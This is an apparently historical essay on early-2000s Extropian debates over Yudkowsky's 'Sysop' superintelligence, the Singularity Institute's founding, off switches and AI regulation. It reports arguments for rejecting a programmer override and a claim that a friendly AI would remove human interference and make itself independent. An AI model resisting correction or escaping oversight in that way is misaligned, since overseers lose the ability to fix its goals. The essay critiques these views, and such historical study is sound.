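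But not knowing whether a plan will work does not guarantee it a 10% chance. The same reasoning would imply that nobody knew enough to be more than 90% sure that a thousand superhuman minds would fail to make peace without a Sysop. Den Otter had suggested that such minds might deter one another or find "some really clever solution". Yudkowsky replied that deterrence would fail because whoever struck first would win. He also said that if a peaceful arrangement existed, the Sysop would see it and set everyone free, but this only helps if the Sysop is already working as intended.

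The example also leaves open who should build the Sysop. A thousand uploaded minds might want one, but they would presumably be much better at designing it than Yudkowsky was. Yudkowsky answered that there would not be time to wait for them. He considered a seed AI with Sysop instructions a realistic possibility before 2015, but not the uploading of a thousand people at once. Another member, sayke, wanted to flee to Alpha Centauri or else enforce the treaty himself. Yudkowsky told him that even Andromeda would not be far enough from a hostile superintelligence. He also objected to sayke as enforcer because he could not see sayke's source code and almost certainly would not trust it if he could.

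### Living at its mercy

Den Otter's most direct question was "Who monitors the Sysop?" Yudkowsky had considered and rejected a "programmer override", which would have let the Sysop's makers overrule it. He thought that planning for an override would create social anxiety, which would do more harm than not having one. "We'll just have to get it right the first time", he wrote. He meant a design that could tolerate flaws rather than one that had none.

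This is a weak reason to give up the only outside check on the system, because it concerns what people would think of the project, and he gave no estimate of either danger. Whoever held an override would rule the Solar System, which is a real disadvantage, but he did not make that argument here.

Den Otter compared the scenario to a government that put a chip in everyone's head to stop them from harming one another. He guessed that most Extropians would be outraged, and asked why more intelligence should make it acceptable. Yudkowsky replied that people rightly distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible. He thought an AI, which did not evolve, was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after women. This answered the worry about corruption, but den Otter was also worried about mistakes, which can do as much damage.

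He raised the possibility of a simple glitch. Yudkowsky accepted full responsibility for estimating that risk without bias, and argued that a self-improving AI should learn to rise above programming errors and even hardware faults. But an AI finds errors by checking its results against its goals, so the check will pass if the error is in the goals themselves. In September Yudkowsky addressed the related fear that the AI would misread its instructions in a way that was logical but obviously wrong to a human. He expected such failures to appear much earlier, when the programmers were trying to teach the AI to count to three, so they would have plenty of practice fixing them.

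Yudkowsky and den Otter also disagreed about how long the Sysop would remain a risk. Yudkowsky told den Otter that if it did not turn on him in the first few hours, he would be "safe forever". Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be thousands or millions of years to a mind that fast, long enough to change beyond recognition. Yudkowsky answered that the basic rules of reasoning are finite, and that an AI would soon have considered every argument that could affect its goals. If he was right, the risk would fall quickly towards zero. Den Otter assumed that some risk would always remain, and even a tiny constant risk becomes a near-certainty over an endless future. Neither had evidence about what happens to a mind's goals when it rewrites itself.

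Yudkowsky thought the real disagreement was that den Otter could not bear to be at anyone's mercy, even when keeping control made him more likely to die, and den Otter emphatically agreed.

### Leitl's questions

By September, Eugene Leitl was sick of hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be. On the 18th, he sent the Extropians a list of questions in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (Leitl, 2000) and asked for answers without hand-waving. Yudkowsky answered them the same day.

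Leitl asked how anyone could guarantee that an AI would obey a set of constraints while it grew by many orders of magnitude, when nobody knew what the result would look like. He added that one piece of code cannot formally predict what another will do in all circumstances. Yudkowsky replied that he was not proposing formal predictions. He said he could tell a skyscraper from a hut without predicting every molecule in the skyscraper. He argued that if the programmers started the AI well inside the range of friendly minds, uncertainty about the edges of that range would not matter.

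Matt Gingell identified the assumption behind this answer. He imagined a space of all possible minds, each linked to the successor it would design. Yudkowsky seemed to picture the friendly minds as one solid region, where each leads to another further in. Leitl seemed to picture friendly and unfriendly minds as so tangled together that a rounding error in the first version could decide where the series ended. The skyscraper comparison does not show which picture is right, because a skyscraper does not design its own replacement. Gingell, who called himself a pessimist, found Leitl's picture more plausible.

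Other questions were about distance. A Sysop spread across the Solar System would have to deal with events light-hours apart, and its parts might disagree. Yudkowsky replied that the parts would no more develop conflicting motives than conflicting laws of arithmetic. But even with the same motives, a part near Neptune would have to stop one inhabitant from attacking another without waiting hours for instructions. The SysopMatter he described in 2001 would put an enforcer everywhere, but every piece of it would have to stay faithful to the original Sysop.

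Leitl also asked what would guard the Sysop against self-copying things, whether they came from outside or arose "in its very fabric". Yudkowsky called this problem "Solar Defense" and said it was no more urgent under a Sysop than in any other future. That is a reasonable answer about invaders, but Gingell thought Leitl had meant something closer to mental illness, which is a greater danger in a future with one all-powerful mind than in a future with many.

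Finally, Leitl asked how the Sysop could calculate every path that society might take. Yudkowsky said it would not need to, because he was not asking it to choose the best one. The Sysop would still have to predict whether each request would harm somebody. Harm is easy to predict from a falling asteroid but much harder to predict from a persuasive lie.

### Judging humans without having been one

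Samantha Atkins, another Extropian, thought the Sysop would not understand the people whose conflicts it had to settle. On 14 September she wrote that it would have to judge humans "without having ever experienced what it is to be us". She thought that training it to model people well enough to judge wisely might give it some of the troubles people have. Dan Fabulich asked sarcastically whether everyone who trains dogs begins to think like a dog. She replied that they do to a degree, and that an AI would lack even the shared evolutionary history that helps an adult understand a child.

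Yudkowsky took Fabulich's side. He argued that humans use their own emotions to model other people's because they cannot work them out from abstract knowledge. A seed AI would not need to do this. If it had the source code for an emotion, it could run the code as a simulation without letting the result affect its own decisions. This explains how an AI could predict human feelings without having any, but not why it would care about them, for which Yudkowsky relied on the AI's goals.

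Samantha Atkins also argued that any intelligent system might rebel if others controlled it and obstructed its goals. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that if humans interfered with an AI that wanted to be friendly, it would remove the interference and leave the humans alone. It would "of course" invent nanotechnology and become independent of human interference. This implies that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of friendliness would treat attempts to correct it as interference, and Yudkowsky had already rejected an override.

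Five days later Samantha Atkins asked who would define individual rights. She also asked whether the Sysop would let her do something it thought was wacky or overrule her for her own good, and what it would do with the humans who were bound to rebel. Yudkowsky's reply on the 23rd was mostly about the Earthweb. On confidence in the AI, he wrote that no course offered "full confidence".

### Goertzel's alternative

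Goertzel's SL4 message of 1 October deals with the same problem as the Sysop scenario, keeping powerful minds from harming others, but does not mention the Sysop. Its closest equivalent to a Sysop is the global authority, or "benevolent fascism", that he thought nobody could impose on the internet.

Yudkowsky's Sysop would not have had that difficulty, because it would control the matter the internet was made of. Goertzel imagined many AIs of roughly equal ability, none able to dominate the others. In his account, they would mistake some compassionate AIs for selfish ones and exclude them. The outcasts might form a rival community with its own standard of goodness, and each community might then try to wipe out the other "in the name of goodness". He doubted that it would come to war, since AIs could change themselves so quickly.

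He did not expect greater intelligence to make such a society better, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed strongly on this. He thought cleverer AIs would be better at both recognising and faking goodness, and that the two effects would probably cancel out.

### Would a superintelligence know what is right?

In March 2000 Yudkowsky believed that above some level of intelligence, higher than any human's, a mind can see which moral decisions are objectively correct. He was not certain that objective morality existed. If it did, he expected minds to agree about it as they agree about facts. He told den Otter that if an objective mind decided the two of them needed killing, and they were intelligent enough to follow its reasoning, they would agree and commit suicide.

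He used this idea to answer den Otter's charge that he was imposing his own values on everybody. He replied that the Sysop's instructions were only a default, and that the AI would follow an objective morality instead if it discovered one. If it did not, no other scenario could be objectively better than his. The idea also made it seem unimportant who became superintelligent first, since all superintelligences would converge on the same goals if there were any to converge on.

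It also made the instructions harder to rely on. Yudkowsky had considered an AI that would upload everyone and then pause for a couple of million subjective years before becoming able to discover objective morality, so that people could enjoy themselves whatever the answer turned out to be. He rejected this because the AI would reason that it could not be sure pausing was right until it had improved itself further. The same reasoning could override any instruction, including the one against harming people.

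Samantha Atkins did not see why the design needed objective morality. Yudkowsky already relied on it less than he had about two years earlier, when he thought that an AI needed no initial goals because it would look for the meaning of life by itself. He now wanted to supply goals in case there was no such meaning. He also told her that intelligence brings the ability to see moral questions clearly, and that he had been mistaken in the mid-1990s to think it brought the tendency to do so.

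Yudkowsky took longer to give up the rest of the belief. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces the change to some time after 2002, when he was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes. He saw that this effect, like natural selection and human intelligence, squeezed the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an "optimization process". An AI of this kind uses a model to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, scores those outcomes with a "utility function", and picks the action with the best score. Greater intelligence improves the model, but nothing in the process improves the utility function, so a superintelligence could just as well fill the universe with paperclips.

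He then concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In another essay, *Could Anything Be Right?*, he identified the gap in his old reasoning. He had expected a superintelligence to work out what was right, but had never asked where it would get the procedure it needed to do so if he could not write one into the first version.

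Roko, a reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening*, objected that not every mind works by maximising a utility function. That may be true, but one possible superintelligence with terrible goals is enough to refute the belief that intelligence guarantees good ones. Yudkowsky had come close to this conclusion in March 2000, when he told den Otter that survival was no less arbitrary as an ultimate goal than "green" or "purple". He later gave up the hope that a better goal might exist for the AI to find. Without that hope, the Sysop's instructions are no longer a default to follow unless the AI finds something better, and everything depends on getting them right.

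### Leaving the choice to the AI

The argument resumed on Extropians in March 2001. Gordon Worley complained that the Sysop would tell him what he could not do with computronium built by his own nanobots. Yudkowsky answered with his standing challenge to name one concrete thing that a person should be able to do but a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger quoted the challenge and asked whether a person could split off her own universe and leave the Sysop permanently, or whether all the inhabitants could agree to leave it together. Like den Otter, he also worried that a Sysop, which would always have to outthink everyone in its care, might change in some unforeseen way over an eternity.

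Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program an AI to be a Sysop. A Friendly superintelligence would take on the role only if it concluded that this was the best way to be Friendly. It would never adopt the arrangement if it was unnecessary, and would abandon it if some catastrophe broke it, after which anyone who wished could leave. He had hinted at this the previous September, when he told Samantha Atkins that the scenario followed from the AI's other goals and might not have to appear in its instructions. In December 2001 he told the Extropians that the scenario was a prediction and not a decision, and that it showed at least one known way to keep people safe from one another after the Singularity.

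This version answers several objections to the Sysop as a fixed institution, but the difficulty now lies in defining "Friendly". On SL4 the same week, Brian Atkins wrote that the Institute was "not about building a Sysop". He said it was trying to build a mind with a low risk of being unfriendly, and that if the mind stayed Friendly, it would not choose to become anything that wasn't worth the risk. Jeff Bone, who wished the Institute well, called this a tautology. He thought people would never agree on what a perfect universe was, or even on what counted as safe, and that it might be dangerous to ask a superintelligence to provide it.

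## The founding of the Singularity Institute

On 1 September 1999, almost a year before he had an institute of his own, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how the Foresight Institute and the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind their list, had been started. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked who had founded them, how they had incorporated, where their first money came from and what their charters said. He wrote that readers could guess why he was asking but should not take it as a promise.

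Four months later Yudkowsky gave his reasons in the Plan. Work would go faster with full-time staff, and running the final AI on rented supercomputers would probably take large-scale funding. People who wanted to donate also needed somewhere to send money, preferably with a tax deduction. He expected foundation grants to pay for the start and Silicon Valley millionaires to pay for most of the rest. He did not count on small donors, because even institutions that court them typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. The staff would grow from one or two developers to a couple of dozen people, including researchers and publicists.

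### Founders, date and purpose

All three founders came from the Extropians list. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met Yudkowsky and his wife, Sabine, there. Sabine Atkins (2000), in *Introducing another Atkins*, told the list that she was 30, came from Fürth in Bavaria, and was a foreign-language correspondent moving into web development. She had moved to the United States in July, the month the Institute incorporated. She and her husband became directors. Yudkowsky became research fellow and was the Institute's only official researcher until June 2004.

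Sources give two dates for the founding. Timelines quotes the Institute's own page, which says it was incorporated on 27 July 2000 under Georgia's code for non-profit corporations. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the Institute, gives 22 July. The tax return for 2000 gives only the month, July. The 27th is more likely to be the date of incorporation, since it is the Institute's own date and the 22nd was a Saturday, when a state office would probably have been closed. The earlier date could be the day the founders agreed to go ahead, or a mistake.

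On its tax returns up to 2006, the Institute stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI, as the Institute is now called, describes the original goal as accelerating progress towards AI more intelligent than humans. The two descriptions are compatible, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be Friendly but in the summer of 2000 thought the urgent problem was getting one soon.

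The Institute did not accept donations until April 2001, so the founders presumably paid for the first months themselves. After that, by its own account, all its money came from individual donors. Yudkowsky had hoped for a millionaire donor, and the Institute gained one in the winter of 2005–06, when the investor Peter Thiel matched other donations up to $100,000.

### A private team instead of an industry

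On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the incorporation, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. Some sections, such as the instructions for starting an institute, had served their purpose. He dropped others because version 2 of "Coding a Transhuman AI" had changed his strategy.

This was a big change from the Plan, where he had warned that a team working alone would use up all its resources on a few simple algorithms and some crude tools. He had proposed open-source development as the remedy, because every brilliant idea would attract new programmers instead of adding work for the same few. The Institute now planned to be the kind of isolated team he had warned about, working in private and probably without an AI industry to help it.

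Yudkowsky's evidence for this cheaper route was a better theory, which nobody had yet tested by building anything. The conclusion was also convenient, since three people could start a private team much more easily than an industry. Yudkowsky kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected. But the Plan had allowed about ten years for that strategy, so every year spent on the private route would push the fallback further past its 2010 deadline.

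The move to closed development kept careless strangers from copying the code, but it also prevented outsiders from finding its mistakes. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had valued open-source users for their ideas as well as their labour.

One open-source project, the programming language Flare from the Plan, survived for a while. The Institute launched it in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to the copied Wikipedia article, the Institute quietly shelved Flare within a year because it had decided that inventing a new language to tackle AI showed ignorance of the problem's theoretical foundations. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003.

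### "We're here to build the superintelligence"

In early September the Extropians were discussing what to call people who believed in the Singularity, and a member named Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky replied, "This is not a cult". He said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian and referred Grigg to the principle of *Independence*.

The next day Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent transhumanist, asked whether the Institute would research the Singularity and ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or "exercise a belief system". She worried that a belief system would narrow what could become an enormous field of study.

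"Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said the point of rational debate was to choose a course of action, not to impress people by pretending to be uncertain, and that the Institute's course was "known to be significantly more promising" than any other. Brian Atkins added that John Smart's website, Singularity Watch, covered the "other stuff", such as research on the Singularity and, eventually, conferences.

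Yudkowsky's reply states the goal clearly but does not address Vita-More's worry. People can build things out of faith, and "known" was a strong word for comparing untried plans. He could have called the project his best guess and still defended acting on it. Atkins's division of labour did not last, because the Institute ran its own annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

### Leitl's case for policing AI

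By the end of September, Leitl had written that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if their projects posed a convincing threat. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people who had managed to create an AI. He also asked whether Leitl would still bomb them if they said that they had worked hard on Friendliness and that the odds would never be better.

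Within an hour Yudkowsky conceded that he was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about relying on the competence of whoever built the first AI. But he thought any system of coercion would make things worse, and that all he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to build the first AI himself.

Leitl defended himself by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers who wouldn't listen would die, whereas their being wrong would kill everyone on every inhabited planet for millions of light years. Yudkowsky replied that if one small planet could do that much damage, and there were that many aliens in range, some of them would already have done it to Earth. He said only Earth was at stake, and grey goo might destroy it if Leitl bombed the wrong project.

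The point about aliens hardly matters, because with six billion lives at stake, killing a hundred researchers would save more lives than it took if the chance of disaster was above one in 60 million. Finney listed four things that would have to happen for disaster to occur: an evolutionary method would have to produce an AI, and the AI would have to keep improving without getting stuck, set out to eliminate humans, and succeed. Even if each step has only a 50% chance, the combined chance is about 6%, far above that threshold.

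The objection about grey goo is better. If the AI might have prevented some other catastrophe, then bombing the laboratory also puts all six billion lives at risk. Bombing it makes sense only if the AI is more likely to destroy humanity than to save it, and neither man had a reliable way to estimate either probability.

Atkins then told Leitl that there were no "Turing Police", the force that keeps AIs in check in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and that he saw none developing. Leitl answered that perhaps there should be. He said the logic of the debate had driven him to a position he would never have dreamed of holding. Still, the position fits his faith in evolutionary algorithms, since a programmer who uses them does not design the result. He asked the Institute to reassess whether it would end up with what it was trying to build.

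Atkins replied that the Institute had to be "the least of your worries". He said it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, while the AI researcher Hugo de Garis was just waiting for faster processors and Goertzel was building Webmind. He added that Leitl's own interest, molecular circuitry, might be what opened Pandora's box. The dangers of other projects did not make the Institute's AI any safer, but ruling out evolutionary methods did address part of Leitl's question, although Yudkowsky later made room for something similar to those methods.

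Atkins had a stronger argument against policing AI research. He asked Finney how a government could allow smart commercial software but forbid the kind that might lead to general intelligence, and whether it would read every line of code that every hacker typed, in an age of strong encryption. He added that a government would have to act soon, because it was unlikely to outlaw AI once the market was huge. Finney expected progress to be slow enough for the public to see the danger coming, and thought Bill Joy's warning was just the beginning. Atkins laughed at the idea of a well-informed public.

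On 3 October Leitl took a more moderate position. He wanted no regulation until AI approached a dangerous threshold, and he accepted that enforcement would soon do more harm than good. He aimed to reduce the number of places where a catastrophe could start. He also pointed out that, below a certain level of memory and speed, even perfect software could not exceed human ability. This partly answers Atkins, because a very large computer is harder to hide than a program. But Leitl recognized that the internet as a whole already had enough hardware, so somebody would have to secure it against worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine.

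James Rogers, another Extropian, called most plans for releasing an AI "grossly negligent" and suggested a precaution that needed no police. He wanted developers to put hard limits on an AI's resources until they had prepared many contingency plans, as they would for a military operation. He thought even a limited AI would be useful enough to help pay for getting people off the planet before anyone released an unlimited one.

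Atkins answered that nobody would contain all the AIs that hackers and scientists dreamed up, and that people would not be living in space within 20 years. He also denied that the Institute had a careless plan. He was right that Rogers's limits would not restrain anyone else, but that is no reason for the Institute to leave its own AI without limits.

### The off switch

In November Atkins joked on the Extropians list about a bunker and a small arsenal, in case Leitl or den Otter showed up. Spike Jones, who described himself as a big fan of the project, responded with a semi-serious question. He said that whenever Eric Drexler or Ralph Merkle spoke about nanotechnology, they mentioned safeguards, such as Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which self-copying machines depend on instructions sent from outside. He asked what the Institute's equivalent was, and whether anyone could "hit the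 off switch" if something went wrong.

Atkins said he thought about safety every day. He said there were no plans for an off switch, though one might become more possible later. The project was still at the conceptual stage, and he expected a safety paper, also conceptual, fairly soon. The Institute mainly intended to reduce all possible risks before pressing the "on switch". He thought the Institute was in a better position than Foresight because it had "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could simulate what might follow, while Foresight had no real control over how nanotechnology turned out.

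Atkins was candid, but he had no answer to Jones's question about what would happen if something went wrong after the start. Controlling the initial conditions helps only if the designers know which ones lead to good outcomes, and Leitl had been asking since September which ones those were. A faithful simulation of a seed AI improving itself is also a seed AI improving itself, so running the simulation means starting the AI. An off switch might not stop a superintelligence, but it could be useful while the AI was still less capable than its programmers, which is when Yudkowsky expected most of the failures to appear.

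Atkins also said that the Institute had found a rival project with a "greater than zero" chance of waking up, due by about 2003 at the latest. The project did not wake up, but if he had been right, the Institute would have had a reason to hurry, which would have made it hard to remove every risk first. He wished there were an organisation like Foresight for the dangers of AI.

### From building AI to trying to stop it

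On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the Institute was now a public charity and could take tax-deductible donations (*SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, 2001). In the longer notice he gave to Foresight (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*), the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was still to build the seed AI that would become "the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". But it was also starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects.

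The safety paper became a book, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001. It described the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. For example, an AI would have no built-in tendency towards competition or empathy unless somebody programmed one. The Institute released guidelines at about the same time, comparable to Foresight's for nanotechnology, and these came closest to what Jones had asked for.

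Yudkowsky still intended to build the AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. He would not say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that was too flattering. He also took no comfort in having had no code to run, since he had fully intended to write and run it. He had long accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he had never really felt that the Singularity could fail. Now he had to say "I'm not ready to write code", in a field where people who said so lost nearly all their status.

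The essay undercuts several of the replies from 2000, including Yudkowsky's wish to be first and Atkins's point that other projects were more dangerous. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he too used to argue that rivals would overtake anyone who stopped to work on safety, before he understood that his own mistake could kill everyone. He "was not being graded on a curve", so even the best project available could be fatal. The same applies to what he told Vita-More, because the most promising course of action can still end in disaster.

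One reader of the essay, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that did the safety work first would probably lose the race to its rivals. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both were right, so one careful project is not enough.

The Institute's official purpose changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's views. In 2007 it was still to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI. By the time of its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the mission was to ensure that greater-than-human intelligence benefits society. The 2013 version, from the year the Institute became MIRI, still included building such an intelligence "as necessary".

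MIRI has since given up on solving alignment (making an AI's goals compatible with human values) in time. In *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it concluded that technical research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". On its website in 2026, MIRI states that its efforts failed and that the default outcome is human extinction. It believes the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until somebody solves alignment. In 2025 it drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its governance team also began research on an "Off Switch" meant to halt AI development in general rather than a single machine.

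Yudkowsky also reversed his position on regulating AI. In the Plan he urged Singularitarians to oppose any regulation of AI development and to evade it if it passed. In a 2023 article for *Time*, which Timelines quotes, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and treaties to stop the work from moving elsewhere.

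This is close to Leitl's point about hardware, and it avoids Atkins's objection as long as the most powerful AIs need huge computer farms. But Yudkowsky added that the ceiling would have to be lowered as training became more efficient. If it were lowered far enough, the police would have to inspect ordinary people's computers, which Atkins had called unworkable in 2000.
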